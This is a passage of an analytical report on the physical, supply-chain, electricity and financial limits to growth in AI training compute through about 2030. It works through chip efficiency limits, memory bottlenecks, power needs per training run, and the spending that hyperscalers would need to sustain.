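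The date depends heavily on the two growth rates. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start at 20 per cent of the total, grow fourfold a year while the total triples, and reach about 80 per cent within five years. If the group in the table grew only threefold a year and the total grew 2.5-fold, the group would reach 100 per cent in 7.6 years. But a group that included Google's and Meta's laboratories would start closer to half and reach 100 per cent sooner.

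A laboratory can make a single training run larger without acquiring more chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a leading run used about 2.5 per cent of installed AI capacity while it lasted. For a laboratory with 12 per cent of the world's compute, that is about a fifth of its chips, so it could make the run five times as large by stopping its experiments and turning away its customers. At fivefold growth a year, this would provide only one year of growth.

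Once the laboratories' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. At present rates, the doubling time of their compute would lengthen from six months to nine. To keep compute growing fourfold a year, with compute per dollar improving 1.49-fold, the industry would have to multiply its yearly spending on chips by about 2.7 every year. Epoch AI expects total capital spending on AI, which includes data centres as well as chips, to approach a yearly rate of a trillion dollars in 2026. If spending stayed flat, the stock of compute would still grow for years, because each year's purchases add to the chips already running and newer chips do more per dollar. If training runs also stopped getting longer and shares of compute stopped rising, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold a year to about 2.5-fold, and would then depend on how fast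 manufacturers can make chips.

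## Limits on chips and memory

The computing power that manufacturers add each year equals the number of chips they make multiplied by the speed of each chip. Speed depends on physics and design, while the number of chips depends on factories, so one can stall while the other keeps growing. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that speed per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Total computing power sold has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, which requires the number of chips to rise by about 56 per cent a year. The table shows how fast the total grows if growth in either chip speed or the number of chips slows.

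| Yearly growth in the number of chips | Speed per chip grows 1.6-fold a year | Speed per chip grows 1.2-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 56% | 2.5-fold, doubling in 9 months | 1.9-fold, doubling in 13 months |
| 30% | 2.1-fold, doubling in 11 months | 1.6-fold, doubling in 19 months |
| None | 1.6-fold, doubling in 18 months | 1.2-fold, doubling in 46 months |

Part of the gain in speed per chip comes from using more silicon, which takes up more factory capacity. Nvidia's B200, for example, joins two large pieces of silicon where the H100 has one.

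### Which efficiency gains can continue

According to Epoch AI, operations per dollar have doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is growth of 32 per cent a year. Growth was faster between 2023 and 2025, at 49 per cent a year. Epoch AI gives two conflicting rates for energy efficiency, 40 per cent a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, which is 29 per cent a year. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, an improvement of 32 per cent a year, which is closer to the lower rate.

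Nvidia's specifications allow a rough split of these gains. The P100 of 2016 could perform up to 21 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the H100 of 2022 can perform up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about 93 times as many.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| More transistors (15.3 billion to 80 billion) | 5.2 |
| Higher clock speed | 1.24 |
| Specialised circuits (more operations per transistor in each clock step) | 7.2 |
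| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 2 |

The H100 cost $34,000 at release, about six times the P100's $5,700. Extra transistors and higher clock speed together increased computing power 6.5-fold, but the higher price cancelled nearly all of that gain. Computing power per dollar still rose 16-fold on these figures, and 17-fold on Epoch AI's, almost entirely because of specialised circuits and shorter numbers. Part of the higher price was Nvidia's profit, so the cost of making a given amount of computing power fell further than its price.

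Using fewer bits per number is the source of improvement closest to running out. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

More specialised circuits could still make chips more efficient. A general-purpose processor uses many transistors to determine what to do next, whereas an AI chip uses one control circuit to direct many multipliers. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock step. If a third of them are used for 16-bit arithmetic, there are still 49,000 per operation, compared with about 4,800 in a bare multiplier. Specialisation could therefore reduce the number by at most another factor of ten, and a chip that achieved the full reduction could do little except multiply.

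Transistors can keep shrinking, but slowly. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 industry roadmap in which the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Shrinking by that ratio in both directions would raise density 1.6-fold in about 15 years, although manufacturers can also stack transistors.

### Landauer's limit and the limits that come before it

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. A stored bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it leaves only one possibility. The memory's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, has therefore fallen, and physics requires that the surroundings gain at least as much. The minimum heat per erased bit is

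E = k · T · ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this gives 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is the value without the factor ln 2, but the ranges in the rest of their calculation are so wide that the slip hardly matters.

Switching one logic gate on a modern chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, at least 35,000 times Landauer's limit. Most of that gap will remain, partly because a bit held in place by only the minimum energy would keep flipping from random thermal motion. Storing it reliably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. A single operation also requires many transistors to switch. Even a tightly designed 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch at a time.

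Wires are another obstacle. Sending a signal means charging a wire, which takes energy in proportion to the wire's length and the square of the voltage. A thinner wire needs almost as much charge per centimetre as a thick one, and Ho and colleagues found that the charge needed per centimetre did not fall between 2007 and 2022. So as transistors shrank, wires took a growing share of the energy. Lowering the voltage would help, but the leakage that ended the rise in clock speeds also limits how far the voltage can be lowered.

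### How far conventional chips can still improve

Ho and colleagues add the two main costs, switching transistors and charging wires:

energy per operation = N · Q + N · C · L · V².

N is the number of transistors that switch, each of which is assumed to charge one wire. The estimates cover the best and worst values each quantity could have in a chip built for maximum efficiency.

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
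| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches per 4-bit operation (N) | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre (C) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Average wire length (L) | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

When every quantity is set to the geometric midpoint of its range, switching uses 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so neither dominates. Ho and colleagues then drew random values from the ranges many times. The resulting limits had a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a typical error of a factor of five either way.

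To compare this with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, because the work of multiplying two numbers grows with the square of the number of digits. This puts the limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings. At one doubling every 2.7 years, it would take 21 years from the H100's release, until about 2043. At 40 per cent a year, it would take 16 years, until 2038. If the limit is lower or higher by its typical error, the range widens to between 11 and 27 years. Even the shortest estimate ends in 2033, so this limit is unlikely to stop progress before 2030, although gains may become harder to find well before chips reach it.

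The conversion between number formats may understate how much chips can still improve, because real chips gain about fourfold from using 4 bits instead of 16, rather than sixteenfold. If an H100 ran four times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, the limit would be about an 840-fold improvement away, which would take 26 years at the slower rate.

A bigger problem is that the limit is too optimistic, because it leaves out the energy used to read memory. Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, but they also report that reading one bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules. At that rate, reading a single 4-bit number would use as much energy as 94,000 operations at their limit. Unless memory improves as well, a chip could approach the limit only on work that reuses each number tens of thousands of times.

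The estimate also covers only conventional chips. It leaves out optical connections, designs that compute inside the memory, and reversible circuits, which recover the energy used in switching instead of losing it as heat. Any of these could change the limit, but Ho and colleagues consider reversible circuits very hard to build.

Electricity is a small part of the price of computing for now. Ho and colleagues put an H100 at $30,000 and five years of electricity for it at about $3,000. If chips became very cheap to make, electricity would determine the minimum price of computing. At the energy-efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, the same work would need about $15 of electricity, so computing could become some 2,000 times cheaper before it reached that minimum.

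### Why generating text waits for memory

To produce one token, a chip has to fetch all of the model's active parameters from memory, along with the session's cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token so that the model needn't recompute them. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, reports that a chip serving few users at once performs only one or two operations for each byte it loads, although it is designed to perform 200 to 300. Training avoids most of this problem because it processes huge numbers of tokens together.

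Serving more users at once helps, since the chip can load a parameter once and use it for everyone's next token. But each user has a separate cache. For example, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters. On a server with eight H100s, the parameters at 16 bits each fill 140 of the 640 gigabytes of memory, and each token in a session adds about a third of a megabyte of cache.

| | Sessions of 1,000 tokens | Sessions of 100,000 tokens |
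| --- | --- | --- |
| Cache per session | 0.33 GB | 33 GB |
| Sessions that fit in memory | 1,500 | 15 |
| Time to read the memory once | 24 ms | 24 ms |
| Time for the arithmetic | 27 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Tokens per second, all users | 56,000 | 630 |

Memory access and arithmetic take about the same amount of time when sessions are short. When sessions are long, the arithmetic units are busy 3 per cent of the time and the server produces nearly 90 times fewer tokens. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would not produce more tokens.

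These are best cases because they ignore delays when chips in the server exchange results. In Epoch AI's model of inference costs, those delays are a critical bottleneck. The speed at which a single user can receive tokens in that model grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, so doubling the bandwidth makes generation 26 per cent faster.

Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing speed for decades. According to the website of ALLPCB, a circuit-board maker, AI chips' memory bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years and their computing speed every 2.3, so the ratio of speed to bandwidth doubled about every five years. Wing VC reports that from Nvidia's A100 to its new Rubin chips, low-precision computing speed rose at least 56-fold and bandwidth 11-fold. If the Rubin figure is for shorter numbers than the A100 figure, this comparison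 overstates the gap, because the same bandwidth can carry more of the shorter numbers per second.

Agents have made the bottleneck more important because they work through many steps and keep everything they have read and done in the session. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that long agent sessions have grown rapidly since November 2025 and now dominate inference traffic. Their benchmark for agent workloads uses sessions of up to a million tokens. A million-token session would need about 330 gigabytes of cache in the Llama example, so only one would fit on the server. Many newer models therefore use designs with smaller caches.

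Operations per second are therefore a poor measure of how much agent work the world's chips can do. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* used this index in November 2026 to find that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw compute. The difference means that the newly installed hardware was better suited to inference than the old, and this improvement accounts for more than a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. In that year, at least, memory and connections limited agents less than the long-run gap would suggest. However, the index estimates capacity from hardware, and one year of growth can't establish a trend.

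### Wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory

An AI chip starts as a pattern on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Nearly every leading chip designer, including Nvidia, Google and Amazon, has the Taiwanese company TSMC print its wafers. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest features.

The number of wafers used for AI chips is not close to any ceiling. A wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100, of which perhaps 50 work. The largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, which would have taken around 400,000 wafers if each chip used one piece of silicon that size. TSMC alone can process about 17 million wafers a year. Most of its factories use older methods that can't make AI chips, but its newest production lines also make processors for phones and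 computers, and AI companies can outbid the companies that order those processors for some of that capacity. After that, further growth needs new factories and more machines from ASML.

The next step is advanced packaging, in which TSMC mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a densely wired layer of silicon, so data passes between them much faster than it could across an ordinary circuit board. A processor needs both memory and packaging before it can go into a data centre, so the scarcest of the three determines how many chips the industry can sell.

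Epoch AI judged that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was probably the scarcest input for AI chips by late 2025. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. In December 2025, a Micron executive said he had not seen such a mismatch between supply and demand in 25 years in the industry. Demand from AI also raised the price of memory for phones, cars and game consoles. Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so a manufacturer that moves 20 per cent of its wafers to HBM loses 20 per cent of its ordinary memory and gains HBM equal to less than 7 per cent of its former output.

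AI companies can outbid other buyers for memory because they earn so much from each chip. Epoch AI estimates that the components of four large designers' AI chips, including memory and packaging, cost about $53 billion in 2025. Sales that year came to 13 million H100-equivalents, so the components cost a little over $4,000 for each one, while an H100 sold for tens of thousands of dollars. A designer could pay twice as much for memory and still make a large profit.

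The shortage will probably last until 2027 or 2028. Micron told investors in December 2025 that it expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026, and it planned to process the first wafers at its new Idaho factory in mid-2027. A new memory factory needs more time after that to reach full output and pass customers' tests. Weaker demand would end the shortage sooner, but a glut in 2023 cost memory makers billions, so they have reason to expand more cautiously than AI companies would like. Part of the delay therefore depends on how much buyers will pay.

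Output can still rise quickly when a company has secured its supplies in advance. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom doubled the computing power it shipped and increased the number of chips by about 65 per cent, to roughly 800,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Wafers, packaging and HBM therefore all limit the rate of growth. More factories would relieve each of these limits, but building them would take money and two or more years. Spending can't lower the floor on voltage or the minimum length of a number. The memory shortage is a delay rather than the start of a plateau, but extending the 2.5-fold growth assumes that all the suppliers will expand together.

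### Dettmers and Fu on whether hardware gains are over

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that hardware has little room left to improve. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do. Dettmers starts with the physical resources needed to move data. Useful computing requires bringing numbers together as well as multiplying them, and shrinking a chip's parts reduces the resources needed for multiplication much faster than those needed for movement. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) summarises this as the von Neumann bottleneck, the traffic between a processor and a separate memory.

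Dettmers says that AI chips reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and that designers have since added features that can each help only once, such as specialised circuits, HBM and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expects the gains from connecting chips more closely within a rack to run out by about 2027. He developed widely used methods for short number formats, and says he left that field in 2024 partly because its returns were diminishing.

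Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, replied a week later in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He argues that developers use existing chips badly, reaching about 20 per cent of peak speed in training and less than 10 per cent in inference. He doesn't claim that chips can improve forever. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary from the company where Fu leads work on low-level chip software, designing software and hardware together could raise performance by another order of magnitude. Fu adds that models lag behind hardware, because developers trained the best models of the time on older chips.

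Comparing the P100 with the H100 supports much of Dettmers's argument. Transistors per dollar fell slightly between the two chips, and the gains came instead from features that designers can't add a second time. But the claim of a peak in 2018 is too strong. The B200 does three times as much work per watt as the A100, which already had specialised circuits and HBM, and compute per dollar rose by about half each year from 2023 to 2025. Ho and colleagues also estimate that energy efficiency could improve much more than Dettmers's argument suggests.

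Fu's figure for training suggests that there is real but limited room to get more computation from existing chips. Raising utilisation from 20 to 50 per cent would give 2.5 times as much, a one-time gain equal to a little over two years of improvement in compute per dollar at the recent rate.

In inference, low utilisation often results from the bottleneck Dettmers describes. In the Llama example, the arithmetic units were busy 3 per cent of the time while the memory was working at full speed, so better scheduling alone would gain nothing. Changing the model so that its cache is a quarter of the size would let four times as many sessions fit and produce four times as many tokens, which is the sort of joint design Fu has in mind.

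Fu's argument about delay also has support. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release, so in 2028 developers may still be publishing models trained on Blackwell chips from 2024. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that only about 27 per cent of the growth in training compute came from better chips, with 40 per cent from using more chips and 33 per cent from longer training.

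The 4.6-fold growth in agentic capacity is evidence against the view that hardware gains were already over by late 2025. It is still consistent with Dettmers's date for the end of rack-level gains, because closer connections between chips may be one source of that growth. If he is right, agentic capacity should stop growing faster than raw compute as the chips of 2027 and 2028 come into use.

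## Limits on electricity, construction and finance

An AI chip needs a building, cooling and enough electricity to run, and its owner has to pay for these before the chip brings in revenue. In 2024, Epoch AI expected electricity to limit the largest training runs sooner than chip production would. It forecast a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run by 2030, which would need several gigawatts, whereas an aluminium smelter, one of the largest single users of electricity, needs about one.

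### How much power a training run needs

The power that a training run needs is

power = training compute / (length × utilisation × operations per joule),

where the last term is the peak number of operations that the chips perform for each joule of energy, including the energy for servers and cooling. A watt is one joule per second. An H100's 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second and 1,700 watts give 5.9 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. Meta's Llama 3.1 run used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, lasted 72 days (6.2 million seconds) and kept its chips at about 40 per cent of peak speed. The formula gives 27 megawatts.

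A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI assumed that by 2030 chips would be four times as efficient, that using 8-bit numbers would double that efficiency, and that runs would last three times as long. Together, these assumptions divide the power required by 24, so it rises by a factor of 5,000 / 24, or about 200, to 5.7 gigawatts. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Power for the 2030 run |
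| --- | --- |
| None | 5.7 GW |
| The run lasts 100 days instead of 216 | 12.3 GW |
| 8-bit numbers save no energy | 11.4 GW |
| Utilisation is 30 per cent instead of 40 | 7.6 GW |
| Chip efficiency improves 40 per cent a year for six years | 3.0 GW |

A company that is short of electricity can train the same model on fewer chips for longer. This delays the release, which matters when competitors bring out new models every few months.

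EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the electricity industry's research institute and Epoch AI, uses growth rates instead. Training compute had grown about fourfold a year, the length of training runs 1.26-fold and chip efficiency 1.4-fold, so power should have grown by 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or 2.27-fold a year, close to the observed 2.2-fold. To 2030, EPRI assumes that each year compute will grow 4.2-fold, efficiency will improve by 33 to 52 per cent, and run length will grow by only 10 to 20 per cent. The low ends of those ranges give annual power growth of 4.2 / (1.33 × 1.10), or 2.9-fold, and the high ends give 2.3-fold. Starting from about 100 megawatts in early 2025, EPRI projects that the largest run will need 1 to 2 gigawatts in 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030.

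The top of that range rests on the doubtful assumption that developers will keep compute growing fourfold even if runs stop getting longer. They could do so only by building larger clusters, and EPRI concedes that they may accept slower growth instead. EPRI also expects fourfold growth to end "almost certainly by the 2030s".

### One site, several sites and the whole industry

Epoch AI and EPRI have published four projections for 2030 that start from different evidence.

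| Projection | Power in 2030 | Evidence used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2024, one site | 1 to 5 GW | Utilities' plans and reported projects |
| Epoch AI, 2024, several sites | 2 to 45 GW | Expected growth of US data centres |
| Epoch AI, 2025, largest supercomputer | 9 GW | Power needs that doubled every year |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025, largest training run | 4 to 16 GW | Growth in training compute |

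The largest site now running has reached the bottom of the one-site range. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing equipment at Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to about 1.2 gigawatts. About 80 per cent of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. From there, a single site would have to grow by about a third each year to reach 4 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and by almost 90 per cent a year to reach 16. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned campuses, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts of computing equipment by mid-2028. One site could plausibly reach 4 gigawatts by 2030, but nothing under construction suggests that one will reach 16.

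Developers can get more power by spreading one run over several sites. The sites must exchange updates to the model throughout training, so they need very fast links. Google has trained Gemini models across data centres in separate metropolitan areas, and has reportedly linked sites 15 to 50 miles apart. EPRI considers distances of thousands of miles possible in principle, though training becomes less efficient as the distance grows. Epoch AI estimated that links of 4 to 20 petabits a second, which existing data centres are on course to have, would support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Finding the power should therefore be harder than connecting the sites.

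OpenAI, for example, is due to use both Fairwater Wisconsin and a 1,750-megawatt campus in New Mexico, which should also be complete in 2028. Together, the two sites would have 4 gigawatts of computing equipment, enough to reach the bottom of EPRI's range two years early. But Microsoft will share the Wisconsin site, and to reach that level OpenAI would have to stop nearly all other work at both sites.

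Epoch AI's range for several sites is so wide because it estimates AI's power by subtracting other uses from total data centre capacity, so a small error in the growth rate of the total causes a large error in the power left for AI. US data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024. At 15 per cent growth a year they would have about 90 in 2030. Other uses would need 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI assumed that the leading company would have 26 per cent of that, so one run could use about 8 gigawatts. If total capacity grew by 10 per cent a year instead, AI would get only 11 gigawatts, and at 20 per cent it would get 59.

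Supply-based projections also tend to be too low at the start of a boom, because utilities plan for the customers they already expect. Demand-based projections can be too high, because they are based on what the compute trend would need, without accounting for whether it can be supplied. EPRI says it doesn't model limits on supply.

Demand has grown faster than EPRI projected. EPRI assumed 10 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2025 and growth of 60 to 70 per cent a year, which gives 16 or 17 gigawatts in 2026 and more than 100 in 2030. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described the world's AI power as comparable to New York State's peak demand, which it puts at about 31 gigawatts. The two figures may be counted differently, since Epoch AI works from chips sold and some of those may not be running yet. But even if the true figure is somewhat lower, growth of about 40 per cent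 a year would take it past 100 gigawatts by 2030.

The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that all data centres, not only those used for AI, consumed 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. Its central projection for 2030 is about 945, which implies growth of 15 per cent a year. Capacity in gigawatts is the most power a site can draw at once, so annual consumption also depends on how heavily the site is used. Running at 70 per cent on average, 100 gigawatts of AI capacity would consume about 610 terawatt-hours a year. That would leave about 330 of the agency's 2030 total for all other data-centre work, slightly less than that work used in 2024. EPRI's projection is therefore consistent with the agency's only if other uses stop growing.

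### Obstacles and growth in 2026

A large data centre usually has to wait while the utility studies its request and builds new lines and substations. Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs warning that the strained US grid could choke the industry's growth. A visitor to China's AI centres, by contrast, found that people there considered power a solved problem. Plentiful power hasn't been enough to put China ahead, though. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's site in Tennessee.

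Some companies avoid waiting for the grid by generating their own electricity or buying it directly from a nearby plant, but this leads to other disputes. When xAI expanded its first Colossus site in Memphis, it ran gas turbines until the grid could supply more power, and it faced a lawsuit for allegedly running turbines without permits. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its campus in Pennsylvania. Two utilities tried to cap the purchase at 300 megawatts, arguing that Amazon was avoiding paying its share of grid costs.

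Local opposition has also grown. The newsletter Faster, Please! links to a report on lawsuits that challenge moratoria on new data centres as unconstitutional. Ruppel (2026), in the industry newsletter *Digital Power Digest*, describes grid strain, public backlash and new rules in Pennsylvania as binding constraints. Cancelled projects are harder to interpret, because developers often apply in several places and build in only one. Epoch AI's projections partly allow for this by leaving out projects where construction hasn't started.

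Despite these obstacles, the largest sites have kept growing quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing 3.3-fold a year. That estimate uses only ten data points, and plausible errors in them give rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, growing 2.3-fold a year. The ratio of the two rates implies that operations per watt rose by about 43 per cent a year, close to the faster estimates of improvement in chip efficiency.

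In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that no site would have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana should hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, compared with 1.1 million at Colossus 2. That is about 30 per cent below the fitted trend, or less than four months behind it. Further delays could widen the gap, but the sites already under construction don't suggest that growth is about to level off.

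### Whether buyers can pay for faster power

Electricity costs little compared with a data centre, just as it does compared with a chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity to run that gigawatt at full power for five years costs $2.6 billion, about 5 per cent of the cost of building it.

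Suppose the grid connection is a year late and the owner can buy power from gas generators at three times the normal price. The extra cost for the year is about $1.1 billion. If $30 billion of the investment is chips that lose their value over five years, leaving them idle for the year wastes $6 billion, so the owner should buy the expensive power.

Building new generation and power equipment costs more than buying electricity, but less than the chips. Epoch AI expected the infrastructure to power chips during a training run to cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips by 2030. Even if all of this infrastructure were an extra cost, it would cancel only about a year of improvement in compute per dollar. Epoch AI also estimated that a developer willing to pay could have large amounts of new gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to expand.

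This argument works better for one buyer than for the whole industry. A company that outbids its rivals for a gas turbine gets its power sooner, but another buyer waits longer. Total supply rises only when manufacturers make more turbines and transformers and crews build more power lines. Paying more also may not persuade residents who don't want a data centre nearby.

Electricity therefore mainly limits how fast AI can grow. EPRI projects that AI in the US will need 50 gigawatts by 2030, about 4 per cent of the country's generating capacity, so the total isn't out of reach. Late grid connections can delay a site by a year or more, and companies that planned early or have sites in several regions will be least affected.

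### Spending is growing faster than cash flow

The same expansion is also expensive. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft raised their capital spending on buildings and equipment from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Wall Street analysts' forecast for the major cloud companies' 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to Reuters figures cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts that year's spending by the biggest US technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2 per cent of US GDP.

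Revenue has grown much more slowly. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) found that revenue at the four companies grew by an average of 16.5 per cent in 2025 and would grow by 15.5 per cent in 2026 on current plans. These figures include advertising, shopping and office software as well as AI.

Epoch AI compared capital spending with operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, at the same four companies and Oracle. Since 2023, spending has grown by about 70 per cent a year and cash flow by 23 per cent. If those trends continue, spending would overtake cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. This is a projection, since the data end in the first quarter, and starting the fit at a different date moves the crossing a quarter earlier or later.

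After the crossing, the companies need outside money to continue the trend. The table sets both quantities to 100 at the crossing.

| Years after the crossing | Capital spending | Operating cash flow | Share of spending that needs other funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 170 | 123 | 28% |
| 2 | 289 | 151 | 48% |
| 3 | 491 | 186 | 62% |

On Epoch AI's trends, Oracle had already crossed by mid-2026, while Microsoft wouldn't cross until the third quarter of 2028. All five companies are still profitable, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30 per cent to $148.5 billion over the year to March 2026, but its spending rose so much that only $1.2 billion was left.

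Technology companies are already raising outside money to pay for AI. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that the large cloud companies sold an average of $20 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and $96 billion in 2025, and expects them to sell $159 billion in 2026. Forkast reports that a separate company borrows money to buy chips and leases them to Anthropic, so the debt doesn't appear on Anthropic's own accounts.

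Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. But the companies that lend against chips and leases are relying on future AI revenue, so this conclusion could change quickly if revenue fell short of their expectations.

### How fast revenue would have to grow

Tunguz estimates that the cloud companies spend $12 on new capacity for every dollar they earn from AI. He puts their spending in 2026 at $575 billion, which implies about $48 billion of AI revenue. If equipment and buildings last six years on average and investors want a 10 per cent annual return, each dollar of spending has to bring in 23 cents a year after running costs.

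If spending keeps growing by 70 per cent a year, the payments due each year on the previous six years' investment equal 53 per cent of that year's spending. AI revenue is now about 8 per cent of spending. To reach 53 per cent by 2030, revenue would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, to about $2.6 trillion. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, revenue would have to double every year, to about $740 billion, because the companies would still have to pay for what they had already built.

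Both figures are too low in one respect, since they leave out electricity, staff and other running costs. They also leave out gains that the companies don't count as AI revenue, such as extra sales from advertisements chosen by a model. A single company's revenue can grow 2.7-fold in a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion in August 2026, according to Ruppel, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. But a single company can grow by taking customers from its competitors, and the industry as a whole can't.

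The size of the economy also limits spending. If spending starts at 2 per cent of US GDP and grows 70 per cent a year while GDP grows 5 per cent, it reaches about 14 per cent of GDP in 2030. All US private investment is now roughly 17 or 18 per cent of GDP. The spending trend will almost certainly slow before 2030, even if investors remain enthusiastic and the revenue arrives. The calculation doesn't show when, but each further year of 70 per cent growth would divert much more money from other uses than the year before.

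### Edelman and Ho on lead times

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and a co-author named Ho argued at Epoch AI that growth in compute would slow well before the economy as a whole ran short of money. They reason that nobody knows how much a much larger system will earn, so investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Investors will probably pay for a smaller one and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Larger projects have longer lead times from planning to use, so investors must wait longer to learn the result of each one.

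| Largest obstacle at this scale | Investment | Estimated lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
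| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. They estimate that OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 1 / log₁₀ 2.2, or 2.9 years. If the longer lead time simply adds one year to this, a tenfold increase takes 3.9 years and annual growth falls from 2.2-fold to

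10^(1/3.9) ≈ 1.8-fold.

The trillion-dollar cluster that the old trend implies for around 2030 would then arrive about two years late. Edelman and Ho put it at around 2035 because they let the delays accumulate. One way to reproduce their date is to assume that investors wait the full added lead time at every step. Each 2.2-fold step adds about four months of lead time, so the first step takes a year and four months, the second a year and eight months, and so on.

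| Value of the compute stock | Date on the old trend | Date with accumulating delays | Growth per year during the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $33 billion | 2026 | Late 2026 | 1.8-fold |
| $73 billion | 2027 | 2028 | 1.6-fold |
| $160 billion | 2028 | 2030 | 1.5-fold |
| $350 billion | 2029 | Late 2032 | 1.4-fold |
| $770 billion | 2030 | 2035 | 1.3-fold |

The growth rate keeps falling in this version, so the curve on a logarithmic chart bends instead of continuing as a shallower straight line. This results entirely from the assumption that investors wait for results before committing more money, and doesn't depend on any ceiling.

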